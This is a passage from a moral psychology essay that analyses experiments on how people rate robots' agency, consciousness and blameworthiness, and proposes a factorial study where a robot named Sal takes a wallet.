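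But people may also have based their lower ratings on what they saw. The agency scale includes understanding right from wrong, controlling one's actions and understanding others, and kicking an old man is evidence that the robot lacks at least some of these abilities. Participants in the first experiment may also have thought the attacking robot was broken, since they rated how intentional its attack was at only 2.86 out of 7, hardly more than the failure to help (2.40). The second experiment offers little support for dehumanisation, because the attacker scored no lower than the robot that did nothing.

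The earlier example of violent Jim's punch suggested that wanting to blame someone can lead people to see more of a decision behind an act, but here a harmful act led people to see less mind. So researchers who describe a robot's crime before asking participants about its mind can't assume they know which way the crime will shift the answers.

In the third experiment, participants rated the human much higher than the robot on experience (5.32 against 2.91), but almost the same on consciousness (4.49 against 4.41) and agency (4.50 against 4.35). If they had taken the two consciousness statements to be about felt experience, they should have rated the human much higher than the robot on consciousness too, and well above 4.49 on a seven-point scale. They probably took being "conscious of" other people to mean paying attention to them. This supports Sytsma and Snater, although people are more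 likely to read wording such as "conscious of the world around" that way than the Georgia State text.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could describe feeling, awareness and control separately and randomly assign which description of each a participant reads. The wallet story would suit this well because Sal can take the wallet the same way in every version.

| What varies | If present | If absent |
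|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Sal suffers when things go badly and enjoys it when they go well. | Sal shows the same expressions but feels nothing. |
| Awareness | Sal registers that the wallet belongs to the man who just left. | Sal registers a wallet but not whose it is. |
| Control | Sal could stop reaching for the wallet at any moment. | Once Sal's arm starts to move, nothing in Sal can stop it. |

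This gives eight combinations. Sal's visible behaviour would be the same in all of them, but what Sal could have done would vary, because control is partly the ability to act otherwise. The description of feeling should leave out guilt and regret because they already suggest that Sal is responsible for something.

None of the eight versions would use the word "conscious". Two more groups would read the story, one told only that Sal is conscious and the other only that Sal is not. If calling Sal conscious changed free will ratings about as much as the descriptions of awareness and control did, and also made people think that Sal had more awareness and control, Sytsma and Snater would probably be right about the word.

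Participants would first rate whether Sal took the wallet of Sal's own free will and how much blame Sal deserves. Other participants would be randomly assigned to the same descriptions, without the theft, and would say how much feeling, awareness and control they see in Sal. Their answers would show whether describing Sal as having feelings also makes people assume Sal has more control, as describing the office assistant Corion as sentient made people think it was more autonomous. Because these participants wouldn't read about the theft, it couldn't influence what they say about Sal's mind.

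If the caring account is right about how people think, they should assign Sal more free will and blame when Sal can feel, even if they are told that Sal is aware and in control. If people care only about awareness and control, feeling should make no difference once they are told whether Sal has each. Feeling might also matter only when Sal has control, since Nahmias and colleagues accept that a free agent needs more than emotions. Free will and blame could also depend on different things. For example, feeling might increase the free will people assign to Sal, while awareness of whose wallet it is might increase the blame.

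Everyone who reads about Sal's theft helps to estimate the effects of all three descriptions, so the eight versions would not require eight times as many participants. About 550 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of feeling as large as the effect on free will found at Georgia State (d = 0.24). Researchers would need about 2,200 people to test whether feeling has an effect of that size when Sal is in control and none when Sal is not.
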